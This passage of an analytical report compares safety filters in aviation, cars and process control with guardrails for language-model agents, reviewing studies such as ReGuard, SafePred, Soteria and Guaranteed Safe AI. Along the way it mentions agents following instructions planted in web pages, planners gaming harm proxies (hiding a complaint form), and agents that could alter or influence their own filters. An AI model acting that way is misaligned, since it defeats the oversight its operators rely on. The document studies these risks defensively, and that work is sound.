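The other two units the ATSB examined had worked correctly throughout, so the aircraft had enough information to reject the spikes. When one value differed sharply from the others, the computers ignored it and used an earlier value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike, but if a second arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers could accept it as real. The faulty unit also failed to mark its data as invalid, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A330-303 VH-QPA, Tuesday 7 October 2008*. A rule that a filter should inhibit itself when its sensor data is suspect helps only if the filter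 can detect the problem.

Unusually for an accident, the exposure is known. *Final ATSB Report on 2008 Qantas flight QF72*, a flyingpenguin blog post that quotes the investigators, describes it as the only known case in more than 28 million flight hours on A330 and A340 aircraft. One event in that many hours is compatible with a true rate as high as one in 6 million hours, at 95 per cent confidence. The data units produced similar spikes on two other occasions without an upset. Airbus later redesigned the algorithm, so this estimate applies only to the old version.

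The Boeing 737 MAX had a related weakness with far worse consequences. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) moved the tail to push the nose down when the measured angle of attack was too high. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor in use read about 21 degrees too high. Indonesia's accident investigators found that MCAS activated repeatedly while the pilots tried to counter it. The crash killed 189 people. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, also a MAX, crashed in March 2019 after another false reading, killing 157.

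Boeing redesigned MCAS to compare both angle-of-attack sensors, turn off if they disagree, and activate only once per high-angle event. The single-activation limit helps even when the sensor check fails, because it restricts the effect of a mistaken intervention.

A more accurate dynamics model would not have prevented any of these events. Even with a perfect model and a valid safe set, a filter can select the wrong action if its estimate of the current state is wrong.

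### The Tempe crash

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo with factory-fitted automatic emergency braking. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in its 2019 report that Uber disabled this system whenever its own software was driving. One reason was that Volvo's and Uber's radars used the same frequencies and might interfere with each other.

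Uber's software first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It kept reclassifying her, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier movement, which it needed to predict her path. It identified an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed the car to then suppress emergency action for one second, to limit harsh braking for false alarms. During that second, the software was meant to check the hazard or the human operator was meant to take over, but the operator was looking at a phone.

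That one-second delay can more than double the impact speed. A car at 20 m/s, close to the speed of Uber's car, covers 24 metres in 1.2 seconds. If it brakes at 7 m/s² over the full 24 metres, it hits at about 8 m/s. If it waits a second first, only 4 metres remain and it hits at about 18.5 m/s. These figures ignore the time brakes take to respond.

Uber's software would not have braked that hard in any case. It was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually when maximum braking could no longer prevent a collision. A filter based on a safety value function would still have braked fully.

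Before the crash, then, Uber had disabled one protection and its engineers had deliberately weakened another. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the encounter with its own braking system active. The car avoided the collision in 17 and slowed to below 10 miles per hour (16 km/h) before impact in the other three. Although Volvo was testing its own system, the results suggest that leaving this filter on could have made a large difference. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay and kept Volvo's braking active.

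### False alarms in emergency braking

Uber had a real problem to solve, since unnecessary hard braking can cause a rear-end collision. In February 2022, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation into about 1.7 million Hondas after 278 complaints of unexpected emergency braking. That is roughly one complaint per 6,100 cars, but the true rate of false activations could be higher or lower, because many drivers never report one and some may complain about braking that was justified.

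Even a rate of false braking that seems low to each driver adds up across a fleet. Suppose a system brakes falsely once every 100,000 kilometres. Someone who drives 15,000 kilometres a year would experience this about once in seven years, but a million cars driven that distance would produce 150,000 false activations a year.

In 2024 NHTSA adopted a US safety standard requiring automatic emergency braking on new cars and light trucks, generally by September 2029. A carmakers' association challenged it in court in January 2025. Besides tests in which the car must avoid other vehicles and pedestrians, the standard includes two tests for false activation, both at 80 km/h. In one, the car drives over a steel plate like those used to cover roadworks, and in the other it drives between two parked cars. The system may not add more than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) of braking in either test.

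These tests can catch a system that consistently mistakes a steel plate for an obstacle. They give little information about rare errors, because a car that brakes unnecessarily once every 100,000 kilometres would almost certainly pass both.

### Learned models in service

None of these accident reports and tallies involves a safety filter around a learned controller in routine service. The Uber car comes closest, because self-driving systems of that period commonly used trained networks to classify objects, but its one-second delay was an ordinary programmed rule. In the process industries, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (2024) found much research on deep learning but "limited industrial successes".

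Plants have nevertheless used safeguards around neural networks for decades. Qin and Badgwell describe a commercial controller called Aspen Target, which added a neural network to a linear model. While running, the software calculated an index of confidence in the network's predictions. When the index showed that the plant had moved beyond the training data, the software gradually turned the network off and relied on the linear model. Another product, Process Perfecter, limited how strongly its network's predicted outputs could respond to changes in the inputs.

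By 1999, their vendors reported 6 and 43 installations of nonlinear controllers, respectively. Like later filters, the fallback in Aspen Target avoids relying on predictions in unfamiliar conditions, but it switches to a linear model instead of changing the action. This helps only if the linear model is more reliable in those conditions, and the installation counts don't measure how often it was.

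## Experiments with predictive guardrails on language-model agents

Aspen Target could fall back on a linear model when operating conditions were unfamiliar to its neural network. Agents built on large language models (LLMs) usually have no second controller. They act by writing text, such as a command that files a report or the number of a button to click on a web page. Most of their guardrails classify each proposed action as safe or unsafe and block the unsafe ones, which may leave the agent with no safe way to continue.

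### Control terms for an agent that writes text

In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) treat a guardrail for a language-model agent as a safety filter. The table shows how the terms apply to a shopping agent that has to keep an order within a budget.

| Control term | Car approaching a wall | Shopping agent |
|---|---|---|
| State | Distance and speed | Items in the cart and clicks left before checkout |
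| Action | Braking | Text that selects a button |
| Dynamics | Equations of motion | How the website responds |
| Safety margin | Distance to the wall | Budget minus cart total |
| Backup policy | Full braking | Removing items in a suitable order |

The true state can include things the agent never observes, such as how much risk its user would accept, so the filter works on a latent representation computed from recent observations and actions. The margin depends on outcomes in the world, not on how the agent words its text.

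Suppose the budget is $50 and the agent can remove at most five items before checkout. The cart holds five items at $20 each and five at $9 each. Removing the five expensive items leaves $45. But if the agent first removes a $9 item, the lowest total it can then reach is $56. This removal reduces the total from $145 to $136, so a guardrail that checks only the next state would approve it, although it takes the agent out of the safe set.

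Refusing to act from then on does not stop the order from going over budget. Refusal is a backup policy that works only in states where doing nothing is safe. An agent that stops steering a car heading for an obstacle can cause a crash.

Pandya and colleagues define the safe set with a simplified version of the safety value function from reachability analysis. They average over possible next states instead of taking the worst one, so even an exact solution could allow rare failures. They also treat each latent as representing a single state of the world, which ignores hazards that the text does not describe.

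### A recovery policy trained on outcomes

A language model scores every token (a word or part of a word) in its vocabulary before writing the next one. Pandya and colleagues retrained a small model from 2024, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, so that these scores estimate safety values. The token with the highest score is the recovery action, and the sign of a proposed action's score determines whether the filter intervenes. The network, which they call ReGuard, therefore serves as both the monitor and the backup policy.

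Training uses reinforcement learning in a simulator and the discounted safety equation. Pandya and colleagues apply the discount once per complete action, because the world does not change between tokens. They also limit the choice to tokens to which the original model assigns high probability, since unrestricted training tends to produce gibberish. The usual remedy, a penalty for departing from the original model's scores, would shift the zero threshold that separates safe from unsafe.

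In the first test, a simulated car moves at constant speed along a track with two obstacles. Twice a second, the model reads a description of the scene and chooses left, right or straight on. The recovery policy can drive the whole course alone because its training also rewards reaching the goal. The table shows the percentage of runs with each of two outcomes, and the remaining runs had neither.

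| Driver | Reached the goal | Crashed or left the track |
|---|---|---|
| Filter given the car's true position and heading | 85.2 | 13.2 |
| Model trained to copy that filter's choices | 81.9 | 16.2 |
| ReGuard | 77.3 | 18.8 |
| Model trained on an LLM's judgement of each action | 44.4 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5 | 59.4 |
| GPT-4o | 31.7 | 68.2 |

ReGuard performed nearly as well as the filter with full information, although it received only text. Unlike GPT-5 and GPT-4o, however, it had trained on this track. The results are good evidence that training on outcomes can work, but they don't show how well a large model could do after similar training.

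ReGuard's monitor also overestimated its own recovery policy. It wrongly rejected only 1 per cent of the actions from which the best recovery policy could have kept the car safe, but it flagged only 56 per cent of the actions after which its own policy would fail.

Pandya and colleagues then used the same guardrail with three language models of different sizes. They compared it with a monitor in the style of LlamaGuard, a widely used safety classifier, which they trained to predict whether the next action would cause a crash. That monitor had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it blocked an action. The cars did not reach the goal any more often than they did without the monitor. Adding a recovery policy barely helped, because the monitor detected the danger too late for the car to recover. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

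In the shopping test, ReGuard kept seven of eight carts within budget. GPT-4o also kept seven within budget without special training, and the small model that ReGuard started from kept five. Eight carts are too few to establish a difference.

A backup policy that works through another person is much weaker than one with direct control. In the last test, ReGuard could only advise a simulated driver, itself a language model. ReGuard was given the correct manoeuvre and only had to persuade the driver to make it. Its interventions reduced the failure rate from 54.7 to 25.4 per cent with an ordinary driver, but only from 67.8 to 57.1 per cent with a driver who followed only urgent-sounding advice.

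Pandya and colleagues offer no formal guarantee. They acknowledge that the method needs a simulator with reliable signals about safety outcomes, which many tasks lack, and that each guardrail enforces one fixed specification.

### Prompting a model to predict the consequences

A developer without such a simulator can ask an existing LLM to predict what an action will do. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) prompts a model to describe an action's immediate and longer-term effects and list any rules the action would break. If the resulting risk score is too high, the agent receives the explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action.

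In tests with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, as the agent, SafePred improved both compliance, the share of tasks without a rule violation, and task success. On OS-Harm, a set of computer tasks, compliance rose from 87 to 99 per cent and success from 22 to 35 per cent. On WASP, where attackers plant instructions in web pages, compliance rose from 54.8 to 97.6 per cent and success from 63.1 to 97.6 per cent. A guardrail can improve both measures on WASP because an agent that follows a planted instruction may also abandon its task.

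The gains in task success depended on the predictor. Success on OS-Harm was 35 and 38 per cent with the best two of six predictors, but between 19 and 24 per cent with the other four, about the same as without a guardrail. Chen and colleagues found that weaker models often misclassified reasonable exploration as dangerous. In tests by Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), whose paper *DreamGuard* presents a rival guardrail, SafePred detected only 15 to 38 per cent of unsafe trajectories on four other benchmarks.

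Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, used SafePred's style of prediction to study how much control the predictions should have. They compared three arrangements:

- the agent acts without a predictor;
- the agent may consult a predictor but can ignore it;
- a gate checks each eligible action and blocks it if the predicted risk is too high, after which the agent has to propose another.

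The tests covered digital workflows from the HarnessAudit benchmark and simulated household tasks from IS-Bench. The main test used four models from 2026, each as both agent and predictor. The table shows the results without a predictor and with the gate. The workflow figures are scores out of 100, and the household figures are percentages of tasks.

| Model | Workflow rules followed | Workflow completion | Household tasks completed | Household tasks confirmed complete and safe |
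|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 77.6 → 77.6 | 23.0 → 22.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 96.2 → 92.6 | 20.4 → 33.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 98.7 → 94.2 | 28.3 → 21.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 97.5 → 94.0 | 27.5 → 26.0 |

The gate improved rule-following in workflows for all four models, but it raised the rate of confirmed safe success in the household tasks for only one. Completion fell in six of the eight comparisons. The gate also increased token use per task by a factor of about 6.3 in the workflows and 3.2 in the household tasks.

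Some of these differences may be noise. When the predictor was optional, GPT-5.6-Terra never consulted it in the household tasks, yet its confirmed safe success was 5.5 points lower than without a predictor. That gap must be due to chance or to the description of an extra tool. Gemini's gain of 12.6 points is larger than that gap, but the small changes for Qwen and GPT-5.6-Terra are weak evidence of an effect.

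Optional advice had no consistent effect on safety in the workflows. Rule-following rose slightly for two models and fell for the other two. Agents consulted the predictor in 25 to 47 per cent of workflow runs. They usually changed their next action afterwards, but rarely from an unsafe one to a safe one.

### Forecasting what the agent will do later

Zhao and colleagues also tested how well seven models could predict, from recorded runs, whether the current action or a particular later one would be risky. Several models detected a much smaller share of risky later actions than of risky current ones, even when their overall accuracy stayed fairly high. As in the wax experiment, accuracy can be high despite missed dangers when most cases are safe.

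This test is harder in one respect than computing a safety value function, because to judge a later step the predictor has to predict what the agent will do in the meantime. A safety value function assumes that the backup policy takes over, so it depends only on whether a safe continuation exists. A predictor that forecasts an agent's behaviour poorly could therefore still estimate the agent's safe set well, but the prompted predictors had no tested backup policy on which to base such an estimate.

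In one household run, an agent proposed pouring water into a mug next to a live power strip. The gate blocked the action and suggested switching off the strip, but the simulator did not allow that. When the agent proposed pouring again, the predictor estimated the risk at 0.45, below the limit of 0.7, so the gate let the action through and the run failed its safety check. The designer of a predictive safety filter has to confirm that the backup action is available before the filter relies on it.

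### Corrupted predictions

Zhao and colleagues altered the feedback in the workflow tests to find out whether agents use the content of predictions. With Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the explanation with irrelevant text raised the rule-following score from 85.1 to 88.6 but lowered the completion score from 82.4 to 71.9. The rule-following score also rose with GLM-5.3-Flash, but both scores fell with Gemini-3.7-Flash.

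Zhao and colleagues conclude that safety gains can persist without faithful use of the predictions. But the irrelevant text replaced only the explanation. The gate still used the original judgement of whether the action was risky, so it could block dangerous actions and some of the safety gain should remain. Task completion fell, which suggests that the explanation mainly helped the agent find an acceptable alternative.

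Two other changes affected the judgement itself. One reversed it, so the gate tended to block actions the predictor considered safe. The other replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a separate copy of the environment. The table gives the scores for rule-following and completion, in that order.

| Feedback | Qwen3.5-27B | GLM-5.3-Flash | Gemini-3.7-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
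| Normal prediction | 85.1 / 82.4 | 74.5 / 77.3 | 72.2 / 88.2 |
| Reversed judgement | 90.1 / 13.7 | 87.4 / 19.8 | 100.0 / 4.7 |
| Result from a copy of the environment | 84.7 / 78.3 | 73.8 / 78.6 | 82.4 / 89.7 |

The reversed gate had the best safety scores, probably because it stopped the agents from doing much, as a filter that always brakes would.

Running the action in a copy of the environment removes most of the prediction error for one step. This clearly helped Gemini but not the other two models, and violations remained with all three. As in the shopping cart example, an action can pass a check on its immediate result and still leave the agent without a safe way to finish.

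### Training, prompting and unfamiliar tasks

ReGuard's gains in driving were clearer than those of the gates in Zhao and colleagues' tests. Pandya and colleagues trained ReGuard on the outcomes of long simulated runs, for a task with one measurable margin. Zhao and colleagues prompted general models to apply many rules about permissions, private information and household hazards. ReGuard also supplies a replacement action, whereas the gates send the same agent back to try again.

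The driving results suggest that a narrow task is not enough, since prompted GPT-4o and GPT-5 did badly there too. A direct test would be to train a guardrail on outcomes in the workflows, but no existing simulator reliably scores every kind of harm the workflows might involve.

Lin and colleagues' work on DreamGuard partly tests how training transfers. DreamGuard is a small recurrent world model trained to predict the next latent and then to recognise labelled hazards in it. Its thresholds are set by conformal calibration on safe trajectories, which limits false alarms but not missed hazards. On new runs from the benchmark used for training, it raised false alarms in 3.7 per cent of safe trajectories and detected 96.3 per cent of unsafe ones. On three other benchmarks, with the same thresholds, false alarms rose to 9.8–29.4 per cent and detection fell to 74–77 per cent. The new tasks were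 not exchangeable with the calibration data, so the limit on false alarms no longer applied.

When guarding a GPT-5.1 agent (a model from 2025), DreamGuard achieved a safety rate of 72.9 per cent and a utility rate of 90.4 per cent, the best combination among the guardrails tested. Each check took about 25 milliseconds. Lin and colleagues note that DreamGuard only blocks actions and does not offer safe replacements.

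*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (2026) reports that raising the permitted risk budget let agents based on four models complete more tasks but made them less safe.

### Recovering after a blocked action

Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, measured what agents do after a guardrail rejects an action. They tested two fairly small models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated airline and retail customer service. The same model proposed each action and checked it against the rules. The checks intercepted up to 94 per cent of non-compliant proposals, but in every setting agents completed at most 5.3 per cent of tasks without a violation. With the checks, agents also used two to nearly three times as many tokens.

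A single violation makes a whole task unsafe. If an agent makes ten non-compliant proposals and a check has an independent 94 per cent chance of catching each one, at least one gets through 46 per cent of the time. The agents also rarely found a compliant alternative after a rejection. The system accepted a proposal by default after three consecutive rejections, but this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of the checked runs, so it explains little of the result. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) likewise concludes that blocking unsafe actions does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely.

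*Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports that fixed, programmed checks raised both compliance and task success when the blocked action would have left the database in a state that made the task impossible to complete.

He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Soteria*, add a plan for what to do after a block. Their system works in three steps:

1. An LLM turns the written policy into logical formulas, and people check and correct them. One formula requires the agent to confirm that no flight has been flown before it cancels a reservation.
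2. Another LLM writes a branching plan, and a theorem prover checks that every path through it obeys the formulas and cannot get stuck.
3. While the agent works, a monitor blocks any call that would break a formula, and the agent consults the plan for another way forward.

The plan plays a similar role to the last feasible plan in MPC. Checking the agent's plan beforehand also covers requirements that arise later, such as reading a file back after writing it. A check on the current action alone cannot enforce these requirements.

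He et al. tested four models from 2025 and 2026 on 207 tasks. The table shows the results for the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, as percentages of tasks.

| Benchmark | Completed, no guardrail | Completed without a violation, no guardrail | Same, best of three other guardrails | Same, Soteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 64.0 | 52.0 | 56.0 | 88.0 |
| Retail | 53.5 | 46.5 | 38.6 | 90.4 |
| Toolathlon (files and documents) | 30.2 | 11.6 | 9.3 | 18.6 |

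Compared with the unguarded agent, Soteria increased the number of compliant completions on all three benchmarks, although it reduced the total number of completed tasks on Toolathlon. The other guardrails reduced compliant completions on two of the three. On the airline benchmark, Soteria cost more than twice as much per task as the unguarded agent, because it writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. On Toolathlon, it cost less than half as much as the unguarded agent.

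Soteria recorded no violations with any model. Without its monitor, verified plans still led to 12 violations on the airline tasks with GPT-5.4-mini and 22 with Gemini 3 Flash. But the monitor enforces the same formulas that define a violation, so a perfect score mainly confirms that the software works and does not establish that the formulas capture the policy. Writing the formulas took a few hours per benchmark, and He and colleagues corrected some and added others while auditing the results.

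## The argument from control systems to general planning agents

Soteria's formulas covered the written policies of an airline and a shop, but a general planning agent would need guardrails for almost anything it might do. *Steering the future of AI*, Digital Watch's summary of a talk by LeCun, reports that he expects built-in guardrails to make future systems safe by construction. The argument is that constrained controllers keep plants and vehicles within their limits, and the new agent plans in the same way, so guardrail terms in its objective will keep it safe too.

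That follows only if the agent meets the conditions on which the control methods depend:

1. The harm can be written as a set of states.
2. The agent's representation separates harmful states from harmless ones.
3. The model's error is bounded in the states to which planning leads.
4. A safe fallback exists from every state the agent may enter.
5. The planner enforces the constraint exactly.
6. The designers keep the constraint when it costs performance.

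### A safety filter for an agent that talks to people

In *Human-AI Safety*, Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) work out in detail how a safety filter could be extended to general AI. They separate people's values, which belong in the objective, from people's critical needs, which become hard constraints.

In their example, a child asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to put a bowl in the microwave causes no harm at that moment, but the child may then choose a metal bowl. A filter that looks ahead would change the advice to specify a microwave-safe bowl.

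Bajcsy and Fisac treat the person's response as the disturbance in the safety value function:

V(z) = max over a of min over h of min{ ℓ(z), E[V(z′)] },

where z is the AI's latent state, a is its action, h is the person's response and ℓ is the safety margin. E averages over what the AI might observe next. They prove that if the fallback policy passes the filter's check at the start, the AI's latent never enters the failure set. This holds for any task policy and for any human behaviour within an assumed range, provided that the monitor correctly predicts whether the fallback will work.

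The proposal is attractive partly because the filter's predictions can improve as AI models improve. But Bajcsy and Fisac expect learned components to allow only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future, so rare events with severe consequences would remain possible.

### Harms that designers leave out

In the deployed control systems, engineers could define failure as a limit on something measurable, such as height above the ground. For a general agent, Bajcsy and Fisac include injury, financial ruin, social exclusion and psychological harm. They suggest learning people's needs from:

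- rules that designers and society write in advance;
- the common sense of a trained model, for example that people need to avoid electrocution;
- direct statements from a user, for example about a severe allergy;
- the user's behaviour, for example signs that a topic causes distress.

None of these sources shows when the list of harms is complete. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) adds that "harm" is vague, because people disagree about borderline cases. A designer can measure a proxy instead, but a proxy that normally tracks harm may stop doing so when a planner optimises it. For example, if a guardrail measures a chatbot's harm by the number of complaints, the planner can reduce complaints by giving better advice or by making the complaint form harder to find. A car's planner has fewer ways to exploit a proxy, because the usual way to increase the car's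 measured distance from a wall is to stay further away.

Some harms do not correspond to any set of states. Whether a lending agent discriminates depends on what it would have decided for an otherwise identical applicant, so a single outcome is not enough to determine whether it does. Dalrymple and colleagues allow specifications that compare several possible runs, but the safety value function scores one state at a time and would need changes to handle such specifications.

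Wang and colleagues distinguish a hazard that is missing from the costs and constraints from one whose cost the system underestimates. Suppose an agent has to free disk space and deletes another team's only backup. If no guardrail covers backups, the plan will incur no penalty even though a perfect world model predicts the deletion. If a guardrail forbids deleting the last copy, but the model wrongly predicts that a second copy exists, better data or a margin for error might prevent the loss.

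Error bounds, tubes and conformal calibration all address underestimated costs. JEPA-Shield's calibrated tube, for example, allows for errors in predicted motion but cannot add a type of hazard that is missing from its map. Tests can miss the same hazards, because benchmarks usually count only the violations their designers specified.

A guardrail can also cover the right hazard but use the wrong kind of limit. If the average cost per task must be at most 1, one task in a thousand may have a cost of 1,000 as long as the others have none. Wang and colleagues stress that limits on an average, on a probability and on every run are not interchangeable.

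### What the agent cannot observe

The experiments with hot wax and hidden rice showed that a filter cannot reliably respond to a hazard that its latent leaves out. For a conversational agent, the missing information may be another person's state of mind. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore distinguish the true failure set from an inferred set of latents where the AI judges that failure may have occurred. Their theorem covers only the inferred set, so if a chatbot makes a racist remark and does not detect its effect on the reader, the guarantee can hold even though the harm has happened.

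They hope that general models can supply some of the missing judgement. In a test they call anecdotal evidence, they gave GPT-4 a conversation in which a user whose parents were out followed an assistant's instructions for making popcorn. GPT-4 recognised that the bowl and plate might not be microwave-safe.

A filter that recognises possible harm still needs a rule for when to block an action. A short conversation rarely rules out every allergy, debt or past trauma, so a filter that blocks whenever harm is possible would block most conversations. The colour-camera filter had a smaller version of this problem when it usually blocked pouring from an empty bottle.

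### People who react and records that mislead

Engineers can use physical limits and tests to bound some model errors, although planning tends to select plans whose outcomes the model predicts too favourably. Bounding human behaviour is harder. Bajcsy and Fisac's guarantee covers only users within an assumed range of behaviour, and if that range includes users who ignore every warning, hardly any cooking advice is safe. They suggest that designers could exclude people who knowingly take a harmful action, but there is no test of what people will do comparable to measuring how hard a car brakes on a test track.

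People also change their behaviour in response to the system. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that completes a million miles without intervention. The failure rate estimated from those miles may no longer hold if other drivers become more aggressive around such cars. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers should assume distribution shift will occur, because powerful AI is likely to create new situations. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a similar loop in robots, whose actions change both the environment and what they later observe.

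A filter can corrupt the data an agent learns from. Suppose the agent proposes driving at full speed, the filter brakes instead, and the car stops safely. If the log pairs the proposed action with this outcome, a model trained on the log will learn that driving at full speed leads to a safe stop. Wang and colleagues warn about this problem, but the experiment they cite concerns policy learning and does not show the effect in a retrained world model. Logging the executed action avoids the error in a model of the car itself.

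### No agreed equivalent of stopping

Successful filters have a known fallback, such as full braking or Auto GCAS's automatic pull-up. A general agent has no standard fallback, and, as Pandya and colleagues argue, refusal is not always safe. Suppose an agent is moving a company's payroll to a new bank when a safety check fails halfway through. Stopping may leave some staff unpaid, continuing may pay others twice, and reversing the transfers requires the banks' cooperation. Designers would have to work out a fallback for each kind of task and confirm that it is available before the agent starts. Some actions, such as sending a confidential message, have no fallback afterward, so the only way to prevent the harm is to predict it before the agent acts.

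Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying an agent for a limited time, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This shortens the period a proof has to cover, but it still requires a safe mode for each kind of task.

### Enforcing the limit and keeping it

Planners often return plans that break their constraints, but a filter on the final action can enforce a limit whatever the planner proposes. This approach transfers well to agents that act through software, because the filter can block every command that fails its check. LeCun's guardrails could be implemented as filters of this kind.

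Every action must pass through the filter, and the agent must be unable to alter the filter. Dalrymple and colleagues require the verifier to approve every output, and Bajcsy and Fisac want a filter that unauthorised parties cannot remove or change. Both conditions are usually easy to meet for a car's planner, which only sends steering and braking commands, but an agent that writes and runs code may have access to the computer on which its filter runs.

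Dalrymple and colleagues also require that an agent be able to satisfy a safety specification completely, which removes the pressure to keep optimising it. For example, a robot required to stay at least two metres from people can get on with its task once it is that far away, whereas one rewarded for every extra metre always has a reason to retreat further.

Even an exact constraint gives no protection if the people running the system remove it. Plant operators switch off controllers they do not understand. Before the Tempe crash, Uber's engineers had delayed emergency braking to limit false alarms. Several of the guardrails tested on text agents also reduced task completion, which gives developers a similar reason to weaken them.

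Dalrymple and colleagues argue that formal methods could lower this cost over time, because developers can reuse specifications and verification tools. Suppose a toolkit costs £50 million to build and £0.5 million to apply to each system, while a new set of tests costs £2 million per system. The toolkit costs less in total once developers have applied it to 34 systems. The saving shrinks if each new ability requires a new specification.

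### Improvement through engineering, as in aviation

LeCun compares AI safety to aircraft safety, which came from careful engineering and regulation. The comparison is a serious reply to the six conditions, because nobody had proved that all six held when passengers began to fly. Engineers found failures and corrected them, as Airbus did after the Qantas upset and Boeing did after the 737 MAX crashes. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a similar improvement in bridges: about 25 per cent of those built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but the rate later fell to less than 0.4 per cent per decade. On this view, a missing guardrail is an ordinary defect that developers can fix when they discover it.

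The record of control systems supports this reply where failures are visible, limited in scale and likely to recur in a similar form. Investigators could trace the Qantas upset to spikes in one data unit, so Airbus knew what to fix. A harm that no guardrail covers may trigger no alarm and have no obvious cause. Past behaviour is also weaker evidence of later behaviour for an agent that acquires new tools or tasks than for an aircraft whose design changes slowly. The bridge figures partly support the case for more theory too, since Dalrymple and colleagues attribute the improvement to a deeper understanding of civil engineering.

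Learning from failures also means changing the guardrails, which LeCun defines as immutable. The two ideas are compatible if the agent cannot modify its guardrails but engineers can, through a secure update process. Engineers would have to check each update for new errors, and the design would have to prevent the agent from using or influencing the update process.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want evidence of safety before deployment. Their "guaranteed safe" systems combine a world model that describes the AI's effects, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that provides a quantitative guarantee. They broadly correspond to the dynamics model, the failure set and the proof behind a safety filter. The paper grades each component on a scale that starts at 0:

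| Component | Weaker version | Stronger version | Top of the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model | Level 1: trained black-box simulator | Level 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | Level 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Specification | Level 2: ordinary language that a black-box AI interprets | Level 4: logical rules that use learned concepts | Level 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
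| Verifier | Level 2: standard tests | Level 8: a search with known coverage after a finite time | Level 10: a sound limit on the probability of failure, with a proof that people can read |

Strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. The learned latent model in LeCun's design would probably be at level 1 on the first scale, so "world model" means very different things in the two proposals.

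For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues propose detailed rules for specified traffic scenarios and a smaller set of core rules that a backup system maintains in all other situations. While the car is driving, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. Dalrymple and colleagues would describe people by sets of possible behaviours, which is similar to Bajcsy and Fisac's assumed range and requires the same choice about whom to exclude.

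### Objections to the guarantees

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that formal proofs need completely specified rules, which physics, chemistry and biology lack. Dickson adds that even with such rules, software would struggle to obtain accurate enough data about the real world, and therefore recommends being "extremely skeptical" that formal verification will soon provide strong guarantees against major AI threats. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that the framework only moves the problem, because someone must still show that the world model matches the world, and would rather have researchers study specific threats directly. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by one of the position paper's authors, calls these the two most substantive critiques its author knew of.

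Control engineering supports the concern about the model, as the example of the car on ice showed. Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated this objection in the original paper and gave three answers.

They argue first that the guarantee can account for the model's uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan verified for n steps is safe with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.1 per cent and 1,000 steps, this lower bound is only about 37 per cent. Raising it to 99 per cent requires an ε of about 0.001 per cent. The calculation includes model error, but someone still has to establish ε for situations the agent has not yet met.

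The second answer is that an AI capable of seriously endangering humanity would have to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This is plausible for the facts a plan's success depends on, but an agent can succeed at its task while predicting side effects badly.

Their third answer is that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes those assumptions explicit. This is a good reply to Hatfield-Dodds, because outsiders can then challenge the assumptions and monitors can test them while the system is running. The reply applies mainly to models that people can read, and much less to a black-box simulator.

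*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) raises a different objection by proving that no finite formal verifier can certify every policy-compliant case of arbitrarily high complexity, however much computing power it has. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. The result matters less for a filter, which can refuse any plan it cannot certify. It implies that some safe plans will go uncertified, making the filter conservative, but not that a sound verifier would approve unsafe ones.

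### The change of course at Safeguarded AI

Since 2024, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded an attempt to put these ideas into practice. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's budget as £59 million. The programme originally aimed to use advanced AI in safety-critical work under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a verified "gatekeeper".

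In an interview with ARIA (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explained why the programme had stopped selecting a team for its machine-learning work. Dalrymple expected many of the required abilities to arrive soon without dedicated funding, and thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have been chosen. Ammann, now the director, writes in the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, that the programme moved the £18 million intended for this work into modelling and verification tools, and that timely international consensus on gatekeepers has become less likely.

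ARIA then dropped a planned second call for applications in physical systems and made cybersecurity the main focus, although existing first-phase projects continue. The stated reasons for these decisions are faster AI progress and a changed view of the risks, so they do not show that a gatekeeper is technically impossible. However, the decisions are a reason not to assume that the world will adopt a demanding constraint in time.

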